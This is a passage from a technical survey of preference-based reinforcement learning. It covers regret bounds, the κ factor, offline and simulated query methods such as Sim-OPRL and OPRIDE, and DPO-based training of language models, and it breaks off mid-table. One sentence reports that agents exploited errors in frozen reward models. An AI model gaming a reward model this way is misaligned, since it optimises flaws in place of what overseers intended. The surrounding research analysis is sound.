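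### Keeping every policy that could be best

Posterior sampling tries a policy about as often as that policy seems likely to be the best. Optimistic algorithms keep every policy that could still be the best, however unlikely that is. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, use the same basic procedure:

1. Estimate the dynamics and the expert's preferences, with a margin of error for each.
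2. Discard every policy that some other policy beats by more than the margin of error.
3. Run the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain, ask the expert about the result and return to step 1.

In *Dueling RL*, each trajectory has d known features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. If Δ is the difference between the average features of two policies, the uncertainty about their scores is proportional to

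√(Δᵀ V⁻¹ Δ),

where V adds up ΔΔᵀ over all earlier rounds. It is large if the two policies differ in a way that few earlier pairs did. When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm adds a bonus for every step of a policy's predicted trajectories, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action in that state. A policy that passes through unfamiliar states therefore stays in consideration until the agent has explored them.

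The regret bound follows from the choice of pair. A policy that survives step 2 is worse than the best one by at most about twice the margin of error between them. With high probability the best policy also survives, so this margin is no larger than that of the pair the agent ran, which was the largest. Each of the two runs therefore loses at most about twice the margin of the pair, and each such comparison reduces the margin of error.

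Corridor B's estimated value is 0.42 lower than the other corridor's, with a standard error of 0.38. If the margin is two standard errors, B could still be better, so the robot walks down both corridors in every round until it has about three times as much data. Posterior sampling would send it down B in only about 11% of walks.

Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret after T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, by

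κd√T + H^{3/2}√(SAdTH) + HS√(AdTH),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The first term comes from learning the preferences and the other two from learning the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, the numbers of states and actions drop out. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds demonstrations to this approach. With known dynamics and enough demonstrations, the regret may hardly grow at all, which fits the benefit of demonstrations in hard Atari games.

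Chen, Zhong and colleagues assume only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, not that the expert's preferences come from a reward. The three policies that beat each other in a cycle would violate this assumption if no others were available. Regret here is the sum, over K episodes, of how far the best policy's chance of winning exceeds one half. The bound on regret grows as √K and also increases with the complexity of the possible dynamics and preferences, measured roughly by how many observations in a row could each still be surprising. When the dynamics and preferences are both linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on √K in the worst case.

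### Why near-certain answers say little about size

The factor κ in the bound for *Dueling RL* comes from the Bradley-Terry model. It is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve σ at the largest possible gap r between two trajectories' total rewards:

κ = 1/σ′(r) = 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ.

The expert's answers give an estimate of the chance that the expert prefers one trajectory to another. To convert an error in that chance into an error in reward, we divide by the slope of the curve that maps the reward gap between the trajectories to the chance. When the gap is large, the curve is almost flat, so a small error in the chance becomes a large error in reward.

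| Reward gap | κ | Wins for the worse trajectory in 100,000 comparisons | Wins if the gap were larger by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10 | 11,920 | 4,743 |
| 5 | about 150 | 669 | 247 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

A few hundred answers can distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 3, but even 100,000 would hardly distinguish 10 from 11. If each step can earn up to one point, κ can reach 22,000 with episodes of ten steps.

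If an agent compares its new policy with a very poor one, the expert will prefer the new policy almost every time, whether it is mediocre or excellent. These answers are correct, but they don't show how much better the policy could become. κ describes the worst case, and the agent learns faster if the trajectories it compares are close in value.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure regret in chances of winning, which can hide this problem. A policy 5 points below the best loses to it 99.3% of the time, and one 10 points below loses 99.995% of the time, so their regrets are nearly the same even though the second is twice as far from the best. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses such a measure, and describes a line of work that adopted it to avoid exponential dependence on the reward range.

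### Exploring first and asking afterwards

In the optimistic algorithms, the expert has to be available throughout, even while the agent is mainly learning the dynamics. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two tasks in an algorithm called REGIME:

1. The agent explores without any reward until its model of the dynamics is accurate enough to predict what any policy would do.
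2. The algorithm uses this model to select pairs of policies that differ in as many ways as possible, by the same measure Δᵀ V⁻¹ Δ.
3. The agent runs each pair once and stores the trajectories.
4. The expert answers all the questions.
5. The algorithm fits the reward and computes the best policy for it.

Step 2 doesn't require the expert's answers, because the measure depends on how the policies' features differ, not on which policy the expert prefers. Several people can therefore answer the questions at the same time. The trajectories can also be reused for other goals, as in Cabi et al.'s shared store, if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

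Apart from logarithmic factors and factors such as episode length, REGIME needs

κ²d²/ε² answers and (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories.

According to Zhan and colleagues, *Dueling RL* needs more episodes and more answers than REGIME. How much REGIME saves depends on κ. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features, and leaving out the common factor 1/ε², REGIME's bound is 10,000 answers when κ = 10, compared with 410,000 for *Dueling RL*. When κ = 150, the bounds are 2.25 million and 2.65 million, a saving of only 15%, because most of the answers in *Dueling RL* then go into learning the reward.

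REGIME asks all its questions in one batch, but only after it has learned to reach every kind of situation that matters for the reward. Christiano et al.'s finding that early questions alone led to an endless volley in Pong also points to the need for this coverage, since their early clips showed only a beginner's play. In Pong, REGIME's clips would have to include won points. REGIME also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so an answer about one situation carries over to others. A neural reward model doesn't guarantee this, and the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments still had errors that a new agent exploited.

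### Reducing the dependence on κ

One way to avoid large gaps is to ask about single actions. In another version of REGIME, the expert judges which of two actions in a state would be better if the agent acted optimally afterwards. If a whole episode can be worth 10 points but a single mistake loses at most 2, asking about actions would reduce κ from 22,000 to 10. But the expert must then foresee the long-term results of each action, which is the difficulty Wirth and colleagues raised about comparing actions.

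*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reduces κ² to κ with an algorithm that needs about κd³/ε² rounds. With ten features and κ = 150, this bound is a fifteenth of REGIME's bound on answers, but REGIME's bound is lower if κ is smaller than the number of features.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential factor for a language model that gives single replies, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible. In each stage of their algorithm, the expert compares the model's new replies with those of a fixed comparison policy. At first this policy is poor, so the expert's answers cannot distinguish good replies from excellent ones. They are still enough to find a policy that is better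 by a constant amount, which becomes the comparison policy for the next stage. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the reward range, the comparison policy is good enough for the answers to distinguish the best replies from slightly worse ones.

The number of samples grows as dR_max⁷/ε². When the range R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while κ is 22,000 and κ² is about 485 million. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than one with a factor of κ² at this range. The range must exceed about 22 for the new bound to be smaller than one with a factor of κ.

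The measured gains were small. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, using another model's preferences. Their method scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for the length of replies, compared with 38.2% for a method with a bonus for uncertain rewards and 36.1% for one that explored only through the model's randomness. A separate test supports the reasoning about comparison policies. After two rounds, training on comparisons with the original model's replies gave an 86.8% win rate against that model, almost the same as the 87.0% from training on comparisons between the current model's own replies. However, it gave a clearly lower average reward.

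*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) removes a different exponential factor. Many language-model methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy, with a weight β, and some regret bounds grow as exp(1/β), which is again about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The new algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, without this factor. But like all other known algorithms with logarithmic regret, it needs a routine that solves a game between two policies exactly.

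### Which algorithms can run

An algorithm can need few answers from the expert and still require too much computation to run. *Dueling RL*, preference-based optimistic planning (the algorithm from *Human-in-the-loop*) and REGIME all search for the pair of policies with the greatest uncertainty. Ordinary planning can work backwards one step at a time because total reward is a sum over steps. The uncertainty of a pair is not such a sum, so this shortcut fails. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to assign an action to every state, which is too many to check one by one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

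Dueling posterior sampling can run as written on small problems, since each posterior sample gives an ordinary planning problem. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) extended the use of randomness and gave the first algorithm with both a worst-case regret bound and a manageable running time. The algorithm assumes that the dynamics and the reward are linear in known features.

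Wu and Sun's algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards and long-run values, then runs the best policy for the noisy estimates. It compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. They recommend this over drawing both trajectories from the current policy, which produces near-identical pairs once the policy has little randomness. The algorithm asks the expert only if random draws of the reward disagree enough about the difference between the two trajectories. This resembles ensemble disagreement, but there is a proof that the algorithm's trade-off between regret and the number of questions is close to the best possible.

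The 2025 algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues is closer to current practice because any standard reinforcement learning method can do the planning. It draws a random reward function from its current estimate, trains a policy on it, and asks the expert to compare one trajectory from this policy with one from an earlier policy. A second version collects pairs of trajectories until their total information has grown by a fixed factor, then asks only about the most informative pairs. The expert can answer each batch at once, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T.

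In tests on balancing a pole, with synthetic labels and ten runs each, both versions did about as well as training on the true reward, and the version that selected its questions needed significantly fewer of them. The proof does not guarantee this reduction, since in the worst case any algorithm whose regret grows as √T needs a number of questions proportional to T. The bound on rounds also does not count the interaction that the reinforcement learning method uses to learn the dynamics. In the pole test, each round included 30 training updates.

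*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model trained without deliberate exploration, using only the current best estimate of the reward, has a total regret below a fixed limit, however long training continues. A penalty for moving away from the starting model guarantees that every reply keeps a minimum share of its original probability, so the model never stops producing alternatives. That minimum shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows, and it helps only with behaviour that the starting model can already produce.

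### Where the assumptions fall short

The proofs assume that the true dynamics and preferences are among the possibilities the algorithm considers. Several require the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies. If an important feature is missing, an optimistic algorithm may wrongly rule out the best policy, and more answers can then increase its confidence in the wrong choice. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) proves a regret bound for a more flexible class of functions, but the true model must still belong to that class.

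Many proofs also assume near-perfect optimisation. The proof by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assumes a routine that, with high probability, finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Their experiment used PPO, which has no such guarantee in general. If PPO fails to reach a rarely visited state, the expert never sees it, and the proof no longer applies.

Finally, the expert has to follow one fixed rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert comparing two trajectories 10 points apart picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers. People press the wrong key far more often than that, so Christiano et al. assumed that some answers are random. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes the fixed-rule requirement by allowing several imperfect sources of answers. Adding sources does not reduce the regret from learning the dynamics,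 because they all judge the same pair of trajectories.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds are far too large to use for planning how many questions to ask. With ten features, κ = 10 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, κ²d²/ε² is a million answers before any constants, which would take over 1,300 hours at the Atari team's rate. PEBBLE learned to walk in simulation from 1,400 answers. The proofs are more useful for comparing designs. They show, for instance, that a larger state space does not necessarily require more questions, and that comparisons with a weak policy soon stop being informative.

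## Sim-OPRL and related methods: asking about behaviour predicted by a learned model

In most of the methods so far, the expert judges behaviour that has happened, so somebody has to run the system before each question and accept the consequences of bad runs. Once an agent can predict how the system responds to its actions, it can generate a trajectory inside its learned model and ask the expert about that instead. Zhan and colleagues' REGIME used a learned model to choose pairs of policies, but still had to run them.

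### Planning in a learned model

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* presents a method called MoP-RL, which works as follows:

1. The agent explores without a goal and records what its actions do. In a simple maze it acts at random. In harder tasks it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict how each action changes the state.
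3. To plan, the agent samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads and scores the predictions with the reward model. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones like them and repeats this several times. Then it carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.
4. At one random moment in each episode, the algorithm saves predicted trajectories from every round of planning. It selects the pairs with the highest information gain and asks the expert to compare them.
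5. The algorithm periodically refits the reward model to all the answers.

Planning already generates the trajectories used in the questions, so producing them takes no extra computation. Trajectories from the first round of planning vary widely, while those from the last round are close to what the reward model rates best. Using trajectories from all the rounds spares the expert from comparing near-identical ones. It also shows the expert what behaviour the current reward model would lead to, so the expert can correct a mistaken objective early.

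MoP-RL can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations. The agent learns a policy that imitates them, then simulates that policy in its learned model with different amounts of random noise. The algorithm assumes that behaviour with less noise is better, which provides the first comparisons for training the reward model without asking the expert.

The table shows results for a maze with 60 answers per method.

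| Method | Runs before the first question | Runs while learning preferences | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |

For a single user, PEBBLE needed 350 runs in total to reach full success, while MoP-RL needed 1,030. But MoP-RL can reuse what it learned about a maze for later users, because the walls stay in place when a new user wants something different. MoP-RL therefore needs fewer runs in total from the fourth user on if PEBBLE starts from scratch for every user, and from the sixth if PEBBLE's users share its exploratory runs.

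The learned model was more clearly useful when the agent saw the maze only as an image. With 1,000 answers and 2,800 runs, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time, or 69% with ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300 runs, although it was not designed for images.

The researchers also taught Hopper a backflip using predicted trajectories. A program gave the answers, using the reward function that Christiano and colleagues had written by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a person could use predicted trajectories to convey what they find elegant. The answers in all the tests were correct, and the program skipped pairs that were too close to rank.

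### Exploring both unknowns at once

MoP-RL finishes learning the dynamics before it asks its first question, so it can spend many runs on parts of the system that turn out not to matter to the expert. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, start with no recordings and learn the dynamics and the preferences together. Their method keeps separate ensembles for the reward, the dynamics and the long-run value of an action. It scores a plan of H steps by

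Σₜ γᵗ (r̄ + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ (q̄ + λ_qσ_q).

Here r̄ is the predicted reward for a step, and q̄ is the estimated value of everything after the planned steps. The σ terms measure how uncertain the ensembles are about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and the method tunes the weights λ automatically. The method can choose a plan with a slightly lower predicted reward if that plan leads to states where the models disagree. Carrying it out provides data that help reduce the disagreement.

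The expert compares segments of what the agent actually did. The imagined trajectories only guide the agent, and the expert never sees them. The algorithm searches all the stored segments for pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. When the question budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a policy it learned during the questioning.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program answering the queries, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% over a million steps of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN. Because the average covers all of training, it depends on how early a method learns as well as how well it learns. Nabail and colleagues then removed one component of UBP2 at a time and ran each variant five times.

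| Component removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| Bonus for uncertain value | 74.3% |
| Bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| Optimistic choice of questions | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

The bonus for uncertain dynamics mattered much more than the one for uncertain reward, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues had found with RUNE. This is probably because UBP2 plans with its dynamics model and plans poorly when that model is wrong, whereas PEBBLE and RUNE have no such model. Uncertainty about the reward also continued to influence the choice of questions after the researchers removed the bonus for it.

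Nabail and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided that errors in the value estimates shrink fast enough. Their proof assumes that the agent learns the reward with a known margin of error, and they acknowledge that they could explain more fully how the expert's answers produce that margin.

### When the agent can't try anything

Both methods need an agent that is free to experiment. No hospital would let a program try unfamiliar doses on intensive care patients to learn their effects. But a hospital may have thousands of records of past treatments, and clinicians who can answer questions.

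In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) draw their questions from recorded trajectories, an approach described earlier in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021). Their method, OPRL, cuts segments from the trajectories, asks about the most informative pairs and refits the reward model. The finished reward model then scores every recorded step, and a standard offline algorithm learns a policy from the scored data. Unlike Cabi et al.'s cycle, OPRL adds no new recordings to the dataset.

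The recordings don't have to contain the behaviour the expert wants. In one test, the recordings contained only trips between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers answered the questions, and the agent learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a complete circle. The offline algorithm had joined pieces of different trips. In another test, the recordings were 1,000 random runs with a pole on a cart. The pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 steps on average in the recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy.

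With only 15 answers in a small maze, OPRL nearly matched a policy trained on the true reward. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement did better than choosing at random on four of the five main tasks, and better than choosing by information gain on three. Zhou and Biyik later found information gain more reliable on fixed recordings. The conflict may be due to chance, because Shin and colleagues averaged only three runs per OPRL result.

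Their study also found a weakness in the usual tests of offline methods. When the researchers replaced every reward in standard benchmark datasets with zero or a constant, the learned policies did about as well as before on many of them. On one Hopper dataset, the policy scored 1,193 with the constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions, so they can do well by imitating competent behaviour in the recordings. A good score on such a dataset therefore doesn't show whether the questions put to the expert were useful. In a maze where the recorded agent had wandered between random goals, the constant reward cut the score from 135 to 31, so a method has to learn something from the expert to do well there.

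### Sim-OPRL

OPRL can ask only about things that happened, and it tries to learn the whole reward, including parts that don't affect which policy is best. Pace and colleagues address both limits with Sim-OPRL, which has one algorithm inside another. The outer one runs the loop:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings, and estimate how uncertain it is about each action in each state.
2. Generate a pair of trajectories and ask the expert which is better.
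3. Refit the reward model and its uncertainty to all the answers. Return to step 2 until the budget of questions runs out.
4. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward after subtracting penalties for uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics.

The inner algorithm generates the pair in step 2:

1. For every reward function that still fits the answers, find the policy that would be best under a pessimistic model of the dynamics. These are the candidate policies.
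2. Among the candidates, find the two whose comparison is most uncertain, because some of the remaining reward functions strongly predict one answer and some the other.
3. Simulate one trajectory from each of these two policies in the learned model, and show the pair to the expert.

Searching every possible reward function is impractical, so the practical version keeps five reward networks and five dynamics networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. It trains one policy per reward network and simulates ten trajectories from each. It measures uncertainty about an action as the largest disagreement between any two networks of the same kind. The designer has to set the penalty sizes by hand, because tuning them would require running policies on the real system.

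### Optimism about reward, pessimism about dynamics

While asking questions, Sim-OPRL treats uncertainty about what the expert wants and uncertainty about how the system behaves in opposite ways, because the expert can reduce only the first. A clinician can tell the algorithm how much they value an outcome, but their comparisons of trajectories can't show what a drug does to a certain kind of patient if the records don't.

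Suppose an algorithm is comparing three treatment plans. The remaining reward functions give each plan a range of values, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertain dynamics.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Penalty for uncertain dynamics | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

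Plan C has the highest predicted reward on average, but after the penalty it is worse than plan A under every reward function, so it never becomes a candidate and the expert is never asked about it. Plan B might be the best or the worst of the three, depending on what the expert wants, so the expert compares simulated trajectories from A and B. If the answers narrow B's predicted reward to between 0.8 and 0.9, B is worth at least 0.7 after the penalty and becomes the better choice.

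After the last question, the algorithm is also pessimistic about the reward, because it can no longer reduce its uncertainty by asking. If it had to stop before asking about B, it would choose A, whose lowest possible value is 0.4.

UBP2 adds a bonus for uncertain dynamics, whereas Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty. An agent that can act in the environment learns something by going where its model is unreliable. An offline agent can't observe new transitions, so it only risks being wrong there.

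### The error bound

The proof for Sim-OPRL starts from the fact that, with high probability, no policy is worth less than its pessimistic estimate. Suppose the best policy is truly worth 0.8 and has an estimate of 0.6. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so that policy's estimate, and therefore its true value, is at least 0.6. It falls short of the best policy by at most 0.2, which is how much the algorithm underestimates the best policy.

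Pace and colleagues split this underestimate into a part due to the dynamics and a part due to the reward. Writing L₁ and L₂ for logarithmic factors and constants, the bound is

shortfall ≤ H · R_max · C_T · √(L₁/Nₒ) + 2κ · √(L₂/Nₚ).

Nₒ is the number of recorded steps and Nₚ the number of answers. H is the length of an episode, R_max the largest possible total reward, and κ the factor from the Bradley-Terry curve that makes large reward gaps hard to measure. C_T is large if the recordings rarely include the actions and states of the best policy.

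When the questions come from the recordings, as in OPRL, the second term has two more factors, α and C_R. α is at most one and reflects how much choosing uncertain pairs helps, which in hard problems may be not at all. C_R measures how uncertain comparisons with the best policy's trajectories are, relative to comparisons between recorded ones. It can be very large because the expert judges whole trajectories. If doctors choose at random between two doses every hour for 20 hours, the better dose for any given hour appears in about half the records, but all 20 better doses appear together in only about one record in a million.

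Simulated questions remove C_R from the bound because the algorithm can generate whole trajectories that nobody recorded. The candidate policies include the one that would be best under the pessimistic dynamics and the true reward, and the algorithm always asks about the most uncertain pair of candidates. The uncertainty about that policy is therefore no larger than the uncertainty the questions are reducing. C_T stays in the bound because simulation can't supply missing information about the dynamics.

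Let ε be the shortfall the user is willing to accept and ε_T the part due to the dynamics. The answers have to bring the reward part below ε − ε_T, so their number grows as

1/(ε − ε_T)².

With a target of 20 points, a dynamics error of 5 leaves 15 points for errors in the reward. A dynamics error of 15 leaves only 5, so the algorithm needs nine times as many answers as it does when the dynamics error is 5. At 19, it needs 225 times as many. If the dynamics error reaches 20, the bound doesn't guarantee the target, however many answers the expert gives.

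The agent may still reach the target by luck. Pace and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good outcome 80% of the time and a second does so 40% of the time. The model estimates 50% for both, but its estimate for the first is much less certain, so a cautious agent that knows the true reward picks the second. An agent that is also very uncertain about the reward gives both actions a worst-case value of zero, so it may pick the first action, which is better.

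### Experiments with Sim-OPRL

The experiments counted how many answers each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives results for a version of preference-based optimistic planning that could run its policies on the real system.

| Task | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | With live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
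| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Cheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer answers than OPRL on every task, but only about a quarter to a third fewer on the three middle tasks. The difference was largest on the Star MDP, a five-state problem that clearly shows the weakness of asking only about recorded trajectories. Every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing them reveals little about how bad it is. The learned model can join the start of one recorded trajectory to the end of another and skip the bad state, and a single comparison then shows how much better it is to avoid that state.

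The sepsis task is closer to the motivating case. A patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood sugar, whether the patient has diabetes and which of three treatments are already under way, which makes 1,440 combinations. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, a drug that raises blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The only rewards are +1 for survival and −1 for death. The 10,000 recorded episodes came from a nearly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random, and real hospital records might be less helpful. The method with live access needed only a third as many answers as Sim-OPRL, which suggests how many answers a better model of the dynamics could save. These counts are approximate because the algorithms asked questions in batches of 100 on this task.

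Pace and colleagues used the Star MDP to test whether each part of the method was necessary. Performance fell when they dropped the pessimism from the final policy. It also fell when they dropped it only from the simulated questions, because the questions then covered regions the algorithm couldn't predict. Choosing any two candidate policies, instead of the two whose comparison was most uncertain, also made the answers less useful.

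Sim-OPRL needed fewer answers when it had more recordings, as the bound implies, or recordings of better behaviour. On the Cheetah task, it needed 50 answers with recordings of random behaviour, 36 with recordings of a moderately good policy and 30 when these also included an expert policy. But if all the recordings showed exactly the same perfect behaviour, there was nothing to compare, and learning became hard again. Some of the benefit of good recordings may come from the effect that Shin and colleagues found, since the penalties also keep the policy close to recorded behaviour.

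### Choosing recorded pairs by what they reveal about the best policy

Sim-OPRL differs from OPRL in two ways: it simulates the trajectories, and it concentrates on policies that could be best. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, make only the second change. Their method still asks about recorded segments but chooses them with value functions, which estimate the long-run reward a good policy could earn. It fits several reward models to the answers, trains a value function on each, and looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

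|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|,

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are two of the value functions. Suppose Vᵢ gives the trajectories values of 8 and 3, and Vⱼ gives them 4 and 7. The expression equals |4 − (−4)| = 8, because the two functions disagree strongly about which trajectory is better. If Vⱼ gave values of 6 and 1 instead, the expression would be zero. The functions would still disagree about the level, but they would agree on the comparison.

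OPRIDE also guards against overestimating the value of a behaviour. At steps where the value estimates vary most, it gives less weight, typically 70% to 80%, to everything that follows, so doubtful predictions of large future rewards influence the policy less.

With only ten answers per task, the average scores were as follows.

| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Mazes with a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
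| OPRL | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

Lindner and colleagues' method also chooses questions by what the answers would reveal about the best policy, and its results were much closer to OPRIDE's than to OPRL's. A separate test changed only how OPRIDE chose its questions. Over seven robot-arm tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement between reward models, and 83 with questions chosen by OPRIDE's own method.

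Yang and colleagues repeated the check with zero rewards, and OPRL looked even worse. On an object-pushing task, the offline algorithm scored 57.5 with no reward, 59.1 with OPRIDE's rewards and 10.6 with OPRL's. Answers to ten poorly chosen questions were therefore worse than no answers on this task, and even the answers OPRIDE obtained added almost nothing. On a sweeping task the scores were 29.0, 78.5 and 6.8, in the same order, so the right questions made a large difference there.

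These results suggest that some of Sim-OPRL's advantage over OPRL comes from its choice of policies and would remain without simulation. The Star MDP is an exception, because no choice of recorded pairs could leave out the bad state. Yang and colleagues did not test OPRIDE against Sim-OPRL, so it is unclear how much simulation adds on larger problems.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

A learned model makes mistakes, and an expert may have to judge something the real system would never do. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made the degree of realism adjustable. Their method, ReQueST, constructs a trajectory by maximising

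J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question and p how likely it is under the learned model. With λ at zero, realism hardly matters. As λ grows, the trajectory has to follow the predicted dynamics more closely. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, which takes more work than the single comparison MoP-RL asks for.

ReQueST also shows the user the trajectories with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the user can correct the error before any agent acts on it.

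The best amount of realism depended on the task. In a navigation test, the agent practised in one corner of a square and later started in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Practice runs rarely came near the trap, so methods that asked only about real runs learned nothing about it, and their agents failed 75% of the time. With λ at zero, ReQueST could ask about any position, including the trap, and its agent never entered it. Reddy and colleagues designed this test to require unrealistic questions. In an image-based car-racing game, the most realistic questions worked best.

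The users in these tests were programs that checked each state against a formula, so strange trajectories could not cause errors in their answers. Reddy and colleagues warn that without the realism term, people may not be able to understand the trajectories.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with people. Contractors recorded the safe behaviour used to train the model and gave feedback on its predictions. The task was to collect objects in a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's viewpoint, so the contractors judged predicted images. The resulting agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. People can therefore give useful feedback on predicted video, at least when they can easily see what counts as success.

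A clinician would face a harder problem. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that a drug restores normal blood pressure within an hour, and the clinician prefers that trajectory to one in which the pressure stays low. The clinician is right to prefer normal pressure, and the answer does no harm if that is what the reward model learns to reward, but it does harm if the reward model learns to reward giving the drug. The clinician might also conclude from the quick recovery that this patient was never very ill, and judge the treatment by a different standard.

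Sim-OPRL's penalty for uncertain dynamics steers it away from predictions on which its five networks disagree. The penalty can't detect an error that all five share, and they can share errors because they learn from the same records. OPRL avoids this problem by asking about recorded segments. It was also tested with six people, all of whom taught the agent to circle a maze, whereas Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL only with a program that computed its answers from the true reward. A clinician might notice that a simulated recovery was impossibly fast, but Sim-OPRL asks only which of two trajectories is better, so the clinician couldn't report this error in the dynamics. Pace and colleagues describe using other kinds of information from experts as a natural next step.

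## Language models: collecting preferences when the dynamics are simple

Sim-OPRL needs a learned model because nobody can predict exactly how a patient will respond to a drug. When a language model writes a reply, the dynamics within that reply are known. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The only randomness in the dynamics is which prompt arrives, so only the expert's preferences are left to learn.

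Exploration still matters, because the expert can compare only replies that the model has written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and the model will practically never write most of them. If two replies differ by one adjective, we learn the expert's preference about that adjective and little else. Exploring here means writing replies that differ enough for the comparison to be informative.

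### Fresh or fixed comparisons

Most current systems are offline, meaning that they collect comparisons once and train on that fixed set, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). The alternative, iterated collection, applies interleaved querying to text. The current model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the expert (often another model) compares pairs of replies, and training on these comparisons produces the model that writes the next batch.

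Many systems skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]),

where σ is the logistic function, π₀ is the starting model and β sets how closely the new model π must stay to it. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] in place of the reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the model predicts that the expert prefers the first reply 53% of the time.

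Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how up to date the copy of the model that writes the training replies needs to be. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated that copy. A reward model supplied the preferences for open-ended requests, and a program checked the answers to maths problems.

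| Updates to the copy that writes replies | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
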